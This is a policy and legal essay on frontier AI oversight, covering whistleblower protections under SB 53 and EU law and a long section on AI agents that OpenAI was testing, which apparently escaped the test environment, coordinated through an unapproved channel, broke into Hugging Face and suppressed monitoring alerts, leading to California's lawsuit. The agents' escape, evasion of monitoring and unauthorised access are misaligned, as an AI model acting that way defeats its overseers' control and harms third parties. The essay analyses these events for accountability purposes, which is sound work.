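The FRONTIER Act would set a fixed procedure, since anyone could check whether a company had hired an auditor. As in Illinois, that procedure alone wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable. The Senate's duty of care would deliberately leave the standard open for a court or regulator to decide case by case.

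A power to block releases would let the government impose a consequence on developers before any harm occurs, which the June order does not. The fairness of that power would depend on the grounds for using it. If Congress let officials block a model under a secret threshold and without giving reasons, it would make the treatment of Anthropic in June easier to repeat. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but wants Congress to require public disclosure and allow developers to go to court. Under those conditions, a court could ask the government to justify its decision even if Congress had never defined how safe a model must be.

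## Employees who disclose

Regulators, auditors and federal testers mostly see what a developer shows them. When a company writes both its safety framework and the report on how well it followed the framework, its own staff may be the only people who can compare either document with what happened. An auditor can find a record that a test took place, but records seldom show whether the testers had enough time or whether managers would have delayed a launch over a bad result.

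### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it. According to the San Francisco Public Press, William Saunders, a former safety researcher at the company, later told a US Senate committee that people who refused to sign would lose all their equity, and that those who signed could not tell anybody they had done so.

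Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and he apologised for the clause that would have allowed it to. Within days OpenAI removed the promise not to criticise the company from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from that promise, unless OpenAI had promised not to criticise them in return.

That month Jan Leike, who had co-led Saunders's team, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) also quotes his complaint that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. This complaint is easier to check than the one about priorities, because in 2023 OpenAI had publicly promised the team's work 20% of the computing it had secured by then. But only people with access to internal records could tell whether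 the team was getting it.

OpenAI's change removed a threat without giving staff any new right to disclose. In June 2024 Saunders and 12 others argued in an open letter, "A Right to Warn", that ordinary whistleblower laws do too little for AI because they focus on illegal conduct, and many of the dangers were not yet regulated.

### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there. He wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 115 million views by the next day. According to PBS News' *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he accused Anthropic and its competitors of not acting responsibly.

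Coxon had much less to say about specific conduct. Mitchell reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would later cut corners or skip oversight steps under pressure to race. He did describe colleagues whose fear of OpenAI and China sometimes seemed excessive to him and helped them justify pushing ahead. A commentary in Fortune (2026) objected that he had offered no emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring a warning.

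The complaint would be serious if Coxon had accused Anthropic of breaking a rule, but he was mostly reporting what people inside the company believed, which his colleagues could confirm or deny. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, confirmed it and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* adds that Hubinger considered current models low-risk and thought Anthropic was trying its best, though it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Another safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to a second article in Fortune (2026). Both men gave their own views rather than replying for the company.

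Coxon left Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain by exaggerating the power of its models. That makes his stated motives more believable, but it has no bearing on whether his forecast is right.

In three and a half years at OpenAI, David Robinson helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He explained his resignation in The Atlantic on 3 October. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he cited OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face and a "kill switch" that had failed to stop a rogue agent.

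His main argument was a general one about culture. He wrote that OpenAI releases systems and then strengthens the safeguards when problems appear, whereas dangerous technology needs the planning and redundancy of nuclear power or aviation. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* includes OpenAI's reply that it was working with more outside evaluators, improving its real-time monitoring, and holding back models when it needed to slow down. The company had just cancelled the release of one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which frequently ignored instructions.

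The cancellation supports OpenAI's reply, but a company can hold back one bad model and still test the next one carelessly. An official would also struggle to act on a complaint about culture. Robinson could help officials more by answering the narrower question of whether any of those 12 reports left out something readers needed to know.

### What SB 53 protects

Besides its publication duties, California's SB 53 gives some employees a right to take their concerns to officials. Under the text on FindLaw, a frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for a protected disclosure or use a contract to prevent one. This means someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a harmful theft of model weights. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that it is not yet clear whom this definition covers. A court could include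 everyone who works on information security, or only a small team that deals with catastrophic risks.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. She doesn't have to be right. She can tell the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem.

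Journalists and the public are not on that list, so the section would not have protected Coxon's post or Robinson's essay. It also would not have banned all of OpenAI's old exit agreement, because someone who promises not to criticise a company in the press can still report it to the attorney general.

Large developers must also offer an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the employee monthly on the investigation and share the reports and their responses with officers and directors quarterly, except any whom a report accuses. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel but needs reasonable cause to win a retaliation claim under the section. LawAI points out that someone with an honest but thin suspicion could use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no such claim. If only five people knew about a test, a manager may easily guess who complained.

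The rules on proof favour the employee. Suppose a company dismisses a researcher a month after she reports a missing safeguard, and says she kept missing deadlines. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the much stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. Records of missed deadlines from before her report would help it do so. A judge can also grant her temporary relief, which stays in force if the company appeals.

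The state can impose only a small penalty for retaliation. LawAI puts it at $10,000 per violation, a hundredth of the maximum for breaking a safety framework. The employee's own lawsuit is a greater risk to a large developer.

### Who lost protection in September 2025

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and every employee. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 narrowed the protection to staff in safety roles, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the removal of contractors among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Governor Newsom's expert group had recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees.

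Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that the drafters took companies' worries about trade secrets seriously. He thought that if too many people had protection, more of them would use it unfairly.

Contractors who rate and test models are among those SB 53 does not protect. If one of Anthropic's contractors had noticed that the biological-weapons filters were not running, told the attorney general and lost the work as a result, the law would not have protected them. California's general whistleblower law also covers only employees. LawAI thinks that a contractor who worked full-time for one company for a long time might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, but someone who rated answers for a few weeks would have little chance.

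Employees outside safety roles are partly protected. The general law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency, and that now includes violations of SB 53. An engineer on a product team could therefore report that the company had skipped a test its framework required, but the general law would not protect a report of a catastrophic danger that involved no violation.

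A covered employee can report a danger before anyone is hurt, so The Public Press goes too far when it says that the law protects most warnings only after someone has been hurt. The incidents that require actual harm appear in the definition of a covered employee, in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, where they help determine whose job qualifies. The critics have a stronger objection to how large a danger must be. The law's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so a model that seemed likely to kill 40 people would fall below it.

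Luskin (2025) adds in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that employees will have to litigate over such terms at their own risk, and that the section doesn't specify back pay or damages. LawAI is less worried about remedies because it reads the section as drawing on those already in the Labor Code.

### Europe's tool and a bill in Congress

The EU lets more people report. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can use the online tool that the AI Office opened in November 2025. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page describes a secure inbox through which the office can send follow-up questions without learning who the person is, something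 an investigator usually can't do with an unsigned letter.

Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) explains that legal protection against retaliation under the EU's Whistleblower Directive applied only from 2 August 2026, so people who used the tool in its first eight months did so without that protection. Unlike SB 53, the directive can protect people who go public, for example when they have good reason to think the public faces imminent danger. But a researcher dismissed in California might find it hard to enforce European protection.

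U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Luskin notes that it would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report in good faith. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, they could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and a worker who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay. As of June 2026, the Senate had not acted on the bill since sending it to a committee.

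### A weak test that breaks no rule

Suppose a developer's framework promises "appropriate" tests of whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen. The developer gives six volunteers the model for one afternoon, finds that it helps them very little, and reports this result in the system card. A researcher on the safety team believes that trained volunteers with three weeks would have done far better. She thinks the company should not release the model, even though it has kept its promise and told the truth.

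| Law | Would it protect her if she told an official? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Uncertain | She needs reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk |
| California's general whistleblower law | No | The developer has broken no law |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Possibly, if she works there | It covers substantial and specific dangers to the public, with no minimum number of deaths |
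| EU law | Probably, if she can invoke it | The AI Act requires evaluations that reflect the "state of the art", so the weak test may itself be a breach |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Possibly, if Congress passes it | It would cover a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger |

An employee who reports that a test was weak has a difficulty under SB 53, because a weak test leaves open whether the model is dangerous. She would have a much better claim if she had run a quick experiment of her own and watched the model correct a novice's mistakes. A law could address this by protecting good-faith reports that a test was too weak to support the company's conclusion.

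If the company had written in its system card that the test proved the risk was low, she or any other employee could report that as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A developer that promises little and words its reports carefully gives its staff fewer violations to report. In the EU, by contrast, the open wording of the AI Act helps her, because she can argue that an afternoon's test with six people falls short of the state of the art.

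Legal protection wouldn't make anyone act on an employee's report. LawAI observes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, published by Public.Law, does require the attorney general to produce an annual summary of employees' reports from January 2027, with names and trade secrets removed. If many of the reports were about weak tests, legislators could learn that from the summary.

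### Trade secrets and incomplete evidence

To explain why the test was weak, the researcher would have to describe the questions the volunteers asked and perhaps the model's answers. Competitors would like to see this material, and some of it might help an attacker. A confidential report to an official is much less dangerous than a post on X, and California exempts employees' reports to the attorney general from public records requests. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also gives people immunity when they confidentially disclose a trade secret to an official or a lawyer. But the immunity covers only reports of a suspected violation of law, so the researcher couldn't count on it here.

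An employee who discloses a concern might be wrong, for example because another team ran a longer test that she had no permission to see. The "reasonable cause" standard protects employees who make honest mistakes like this, which is necessary because few of them see everything. An official who receives her report can ask the company for the rest of the evidence, but readers of a leaked document cannot. This is a good reason to go to a regulator first, provided the regulator has staff who will follow up.

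When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn, outsiders had very little information with which to judge the decision. Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had each posted about the risks of AI in the preceding weeks. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, and The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that the matter included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates models. The three published a letter asking OpenAI's board and safety committees to protect open discussion of safety. OpenAI replied on 9 October that it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

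Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, accepted that safety researchers can't have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but said the kind of information the three had mishandled mattered a great deal (凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) quotes his post). SB 53 doesn't list outside evaluators among the people an employee may tell, so sharing information with one would not in itself be a protected disclosure. If any of the three had also gone to the attorney general and could show that this contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove its reasons in court.

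## The Hugging Face intrusion and California's lawsuit against OpenAI

An employee can warn an official about a danger before it hurts anyone, but a court usually examines a company's conduct afterwards. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. No rule specified how OpenAI should contain such a test, and the break-in reportedly fell outside SB 53, California's frontier AI law. California sued OpenAI in November under much older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, so a court may have to decide how a careful developer would have behaved.

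### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never meant to release. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. In its first account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broken in to get them.

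The known damage was limited. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents obtained some of Hugging Face's credentials and internal data and copied four private code repositories, but did not affect OpenAI's customer data. The scale of the attack was more alarming. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the evaluation group METR found about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel that OpenAI had not approved.

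| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet without permission | An internal team at OpenAI saw some of this |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test didn't need to stop | OpenAI's on-call responders |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken over an internal software system, and shut it down | OpenAI's incident responders |
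| 8–13 July | Agents got back onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's security team, which stopped the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an AI agent | The public |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity and linked it to Hugging Face | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The public |
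| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published an independent one | The public |

OpenAI's staff therefore had at least three warnings before the break-in. After the 5 July warning, they revoked the agents' credentials and told the software's maker about a flaw the agents had used. But OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The company accepts in its report that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

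OpenAI and California differ on how OpenAI found out about the attack. OpenAI says it detected suspicious activity itself on 19 July, contacted Hugging Face, and told Hugging Face the next day that OpenAI's models were probably responsible. California says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. In both accounts, Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack publicly by the time OpenAI connected it to its own models.

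OpenAI immediately came under pressure to explain itself. Its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions at a press event on 23 July, and the next day the company promised a technical report, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face had published its own 23-page report by the end of July, according to a second Fortune article (2026), and OpenAI published its report four weeks later.

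METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which OpenAI arranged, describes how two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. They concentrated on how the agents behaved between 7 and 13 July. Their work helps outsiders check what the agents did that week, but it is much less help in checking what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June. Those earlier weeks matter most in deciding whether the company was careless, but the public has had to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of them.

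### The gap in SB 53

The break-in fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The law requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents". All four involve a frontier model, so the research model would first have to exceed the law's computing threshold. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes that model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which doesn't establish whether it exceeds the threshold. Even if both models qualified, the break-in would not fit the rest of the definition well.

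Accessing a frontier model's weights without authorisation, or altering or stealing them, counts if it results in death or bodily injury. The agents took credentials and code from Hugging Face, and nobody has reported an injury.

Loss of control of a frontier model also counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI lost control of its agents. But under this clause, a developer whose uncontrolled model moved through other companies' systems for months would have no duty to report it if nobody was hurt.

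Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. The intrusion was the kind of event the law covers, a cyberattack by models that had escaped their developer's control, but it was almost certainly too small to qualify. Neither company has disclosed harm close to the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

The clause on deception comes closest to applying, and it doesn't require an injury. It covers a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The model must do this outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents did get around OpenAI's controls, but it isn't clear that this counts as deceiving the company. OpenAI could also argue that it was running a test that told the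 models to find complex ways to attack. The state could answer that the test was meant to elicit attacks on practice targets, not on OpenAI's own controls, and that some of the escapes in May happened during ordinary training tasks. If OpenAI disputed the catastrophic risk, its own description of the attack as a "warning shot" would not help it.

OpenAI therefore has a good but not certain argument that it had nothing to report. Its position may be weaker on a later discovery, disclosed in October, that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the agents did this by deception and outside a test, their conduct would fit the clause much better.

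The gap mattered little in late July, because OpenAI told the public within about two days of noticing the activity and SB 53 would have allowed it 15 days. It mattered more in May. If the law had covered any unauthorised escape onto the internet, OpenAI would have had to report to the state by about 10 June what its staff saw around 26 May, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. California's Office of Emergency Services couldn't have ordered the company to stop testing, but it could have asked how the agents got out.

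SB 53's other main duty, to follow a published safety framework, may not have covered the research model either. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, says this document largely covers models deployed outside the company, whereas OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework also covers internal ones. If so, some of OpenAI's most relevant promises are in a document that California may be unable to enforce. However, SB 53 requires a framework to address the dangers of internal use, so the state could question whether the new framework is complete.

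### OpenAI asks for a wider law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to widen SB 53 so that developers would have to monitor their models during development. The Next Web reports that the company's definition of the incidents to look for included only conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would clearly include the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not include the takeover that staff discovered on 5 July, because the agents had compromised OpenAI's own system. A definition that also covered a developer's own systems would give the state earlier warning.

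The Next Web collected the responses. Nathan Calvin of Encode found it "a little funny" that OpenAI now claimed to support a law it had resisted, but he welcomed the request. He thought the idea that a model could be dangerous before release was still new to many policymakers, and that it helped to hear it from a developer. Business Insider's Pranav Dixit was more cynical, saying that OpenAI could advertise how well its unreleased models hacked and then take credit for slowing them down. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, wrote that companies could not complain about an irresponsible race while fighting reasonable rules.

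The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, and the AI laws that Governor Newsom signed in September dealt with auditors instead. OpenAI promised in the technical report to monitor its own research more, but no law requires this yet, so the company can change its mind.

### From a letter to a lawsuit

Fifteen state attorneys general had already demanded an account from OpenAI in a letter to its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 3 August (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). All 15 were Republicans, while California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is a Democrat, so the pressure on OpenAI has come from both parties.

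In its letter, the coalition asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material, including any concerns about the safeguards around its tests. It didn't ask the company to publish or explain anything, although the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office presents the letter as a demand for openness in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A court can punish a company that destroys evidence it should have kept, so the request had some force even without a lawsuit. The coalition also told OpenAI not to retaliate against whistleblowers, and to stop its advanced hacking tests until it could show that it could run them safely. Stopping would have had a drawback, since developers use such tests to learn what a model can do before they release it.

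Alabama went further later that month, ordering OpenAI to produce documents in a subpoena under the state's deceptive trade practices law (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *In the Matter of*, 2026). California served its own subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* mentions one in October. Both dates may be right, because California's complaint refers to "subpoenas".

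In that complaint, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. The state says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. This is one of the easier disputes for a judge to resolve, because the judge can compare what the state subpoenaed with what OpenAI sent.

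According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta then described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents", in a statement quoted by CBS News. IBTimes UK points out that these were cases the company reported, not separately confirmed cyberattacks, though Bonta's wording could suggest 80 similar attacks. Under a broad definition, a loss of control might include an agent briefly opening a forbidden web page. California says it is still waiting for details, and without them the public can't tell how many of the 80 were serious.

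### The two claims

Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it oversees. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

California's first claim is under its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI told customers and the public it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, but failed to follow its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. To prove a fraudulent practice, the state has to show that the statements were likely to mislead people. It doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive them or that anyone lost money.

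OpenAI's own statements are the standard here, as they were in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, although this law applies to every business and has no provisions on safety frameworks. The state can point to OpenAI's acknowledgement, quoted in Not For Private Gain, that the monitors that read its models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". OpenAI could reply that it had promised such monitoring only for released products or for employees' everyday use of its models. A court would have to examine exactly what OpenAI said and which models it was referring to.

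The other claim is public nuisance, which is a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to. The traditional example is a factory whose smoke drifts over a town. A court weighs the harm against the social value of the activity. California argues that unsafe testing puts anyone with an internet connection at risk, and that this risk outweighs the value of the testing. OpenAI may answer that Hugging Face is one company and that the tests help protect the public. To meet the first objection, California alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked or gained access to public websites, code databases and foreign government databases holding health information.

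Courts have disagreed about how broadly to apply this old doctrine. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance finding against companies that had promoted lead paint for home use while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids and warned against using the doctrine to regulate products. The California decision is more useful to Bonta because he has to persuade a California court and can show that some OpenAI staff knew about escapes in May.

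The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, return money it acquired unfairly, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents against the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), which is trivial for OpenAI. But courts can instead count each misleading message as a violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, largely because the company had sent so many misleading communications about its pelvic mesh implants.

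The state has also asked for an injunction, which could matter more than the money. A judge might order OpenAI to monitor every hacking test, or to stop a test as soon as an agent reaches the internet. Either order would be a fixed standard of the kind frontier AI lacks, though it would bind only OpenAI.

Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published detailed reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for recognising when agents act against instructions.

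### What California did not plead

Neither claim is for a violation of SB 53, and the complaint's caption and introduction do not mention that law. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because a business practice that breaks another law can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law. But the state would then have to explain which SB 53 duty OpenAI had broken, and the reporting duty is a poor candidate.

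The suit also has no separate claim for breach of the agreement OpenAI made with Bonta's office in 2025 over its restructuring. California and Delaware let OpenAI become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and secured 20 concessions in return. The most important, according to Not For Private Gain, requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit everyone, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit oversees those decisions and can halt a release.

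OpenAI accepted these terms in writing, so they are closer to a rule set in advance than anything in the lawsuit. Some evidence suggests that they work. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in another case that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. But it is unclear whether anyone told the committee about the escapes in May and June. Its members also serve part-time and have no publicly known staff. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to appoint a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, and had not done so by September.

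A claim based on the attack itself would be hard to prove. The state would have to find out who decided to restart the tests on 7 July and why. If engineers made the decision without consulting the directors, the company would not have broken a rule about what directors may consider, even if the decision was careless. Documents from the current suit might show who made the decision and why.

### How a court can find carelessness without a rule

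Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports the state's view that OpenAI's poor security made the attack "entirely foreseeable". Foreseeability is central to negligence, the area of law where courts have the most practice judging conduct that no rule covered. California hasn't pleaded negligence, but a court that considers whether OpenAI's testing was unreasonable will face similar questions.

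Two American cases about boats show how judges approach them. In March 1928, two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off the New Jersey coast. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Most tug owners didn't supply radios. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a cheap and useful device. Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but a court can still find a whole industry's practice negligent.

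That would make it harder for OpenAI to defend its testing by pointing out that its competitors' models had escaped too. OpenAI also had something like the missing radio, an automatic review system that it uses in its released products. When OpenAI later ran the system on records of the attack, it found that the system would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions (CyberScoop quotes the passage). OpenAI could reply that it had to remove safeguards to measure what the models could do. That is a good reason to turn off a filter that blocks hacking, but a much weaker reason not to run a monitor that only alerts a human.

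The other case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), gives a rough formula for carelessness. A barge with nobody aboard to look after it broke loose in New York harbour and sank. Hand wrote that an owner is careless to skip a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss the accident would cause.

Suppose constant human monitoring of a series of hacking tests would cost $1 million and reduce the chance of a break-in from 4% to 1%. If a break-in would cost its victims $50 million, the monitoring would prevent an average of $1.5 million in losses (0.03 × $50 million), and a developer that went without it would be negligent. If the monitoring cost $2 million, the developer would not be negligent under the formula. Britain's offshore safety regulator probably still wouldn't excuse the developer, because the cost is not grossly disproportionate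 to the benefit.

Each of these numbers would be very hard to estimate in OpenAI's case. An attack like this had never happened before, so there was no record to calculate a 4% chance from. The 80 losses of control would help only if the court knew how many tests OpenAI had run and how serious each escape was. Only OpenAI knows what its precautions cost, and it has a reason to emphasise the expense. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes the company as saying its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

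The size of the possible loss is the hardest input to estimate. The agents that copied four code repositories might have done far more damage in a hospital's network. Nobody can say whether the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from such tests is closer to 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million. The higher probability would add $10 million to the expected loss and justify almost any monitoring, while the lower would add only $100,000.

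Judges and juries seldom do this arithmetic, and they may not need to here. They could instead ask whether a reasonable company would have resumed the tests two days after finding that its agents had taken over an internal system.

### Florida's suit and Anthropic's investors

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June, before the attack, over harm to people who use ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's Office says in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* that the company ignored warnings from experts, put children at risk and falsely assured the public that its product was safe. The complaint relies on the state's law against unfair practices and on common law, the judge-made rules that include negligence. PPC Land counts ten claims, for which Florida seeks damages and penalties.

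A negligence claim requires a closer link between conduct and injury than California has to prove. Florida would need to show that OpenAI owed someone a duty of care, failed to meet it, and caused a particular harm as a result. In a case about a chatbot's advice, the two sides may dispute whether the user would have acted the same way without it. Hugging Face could prove causation more easily if it sued OpenAI, since both companies agree on who broke in, but it would have to quantify its losses.

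Investors became possible plaintiffs too when Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. If a company's registration statement, the document it files before selling shares to the public, is materially misleading, people who bought those shares can sue without proving that the company meant to mislead them. For later statements, such as a system card, they would generally have to prove that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was. Suppose a listed developer called its model's risk "low" without disclosing a serious escape, and its shares fell from $100 to $80 when the escape became public. Calling "low" an opinion might not protect the developer, because the US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion can mislead if it omits important facts about its basis. An investor could then claim up to $20 a share, and with millions of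 shares the total could far exceed the penalties in SB 53. However, securities law protects investors rather than the people whose systems the model attacked, so a developer that candidly told investors its agents might hack strangers would face little risk under it.

| Claim | What the plaintiff mainly has to show | Must someone have suffered a loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair competition, brought by the state | An unlawful or unfair practice, or statements likely to mislead | No |
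| Public nuisance | A substantial and unreasonable interference with the public | Not necessarily, if the threat is serious enough |
| Negligence | Careless conduct that caused a particular harm | Yes |
| Misleading investors | A false or misleading statement that mattered to the share price | Yes, on the shares |

### The price of judging afterwards

The main attraction of going to court is that broad laws apply to events nobody foresaw. The legislators who wrote SB 53 in 2025 tried to list the dangerous incidents, but they apparently missed one of the most important, which happened within a year. Laws about unfairness and nuisance have no such list. Unlike readers of a system card, a court can also compel documents and testimony, which may be the only way to learn why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue.

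Courts are slow, though. The tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper* waited more than four years for the appeals court's decision. Radios changed little in that time, but a 2030 ruling on OpenAI's testing would concern models the company had long since replaced. A judge could order some measures much earlier through a preliminary injunction, but the state would first have to show that it was likely to win.

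Hindsight makes the judgement less fair. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, 24% of people who didn't know whether a flood would happen thought a city should pay for a precaution against it, but 57% of those who knew a flood had happened thought the city was negligent for not taking the precaution. A jury that knows about Hugging Face will find the alert of 27 June more ominous than it looked to the person on call. This argument helps OpenAI less than it usually would a defendant, because OpenAI's staff recorded the warnings at the time, and the takeover they found on 5 July was serious even without hindsight.

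Litigation may also make companies less candid. The technical report gives the state many of the dates and admissions it needs for its case. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still left some matters undisclosed. The company's lawyers may want to leave out more next time. A law requiring a full report after every escape would reduce this problem, since a company could no longer protect itself by saying less.

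OpenAI's complaint that it was singled out has some merit. Anthropic's and Meta's models also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Bonta has sued neither company. An attorney general with limited staff has to choose which case to bring first, and Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious in scope and impact. But Bonta hasn't said at what point he would sue another company over a similar failure, so Anthropic and Meta can only guess. California also has a financial reason to be lenient with the industry. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI investment, half of it tied to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

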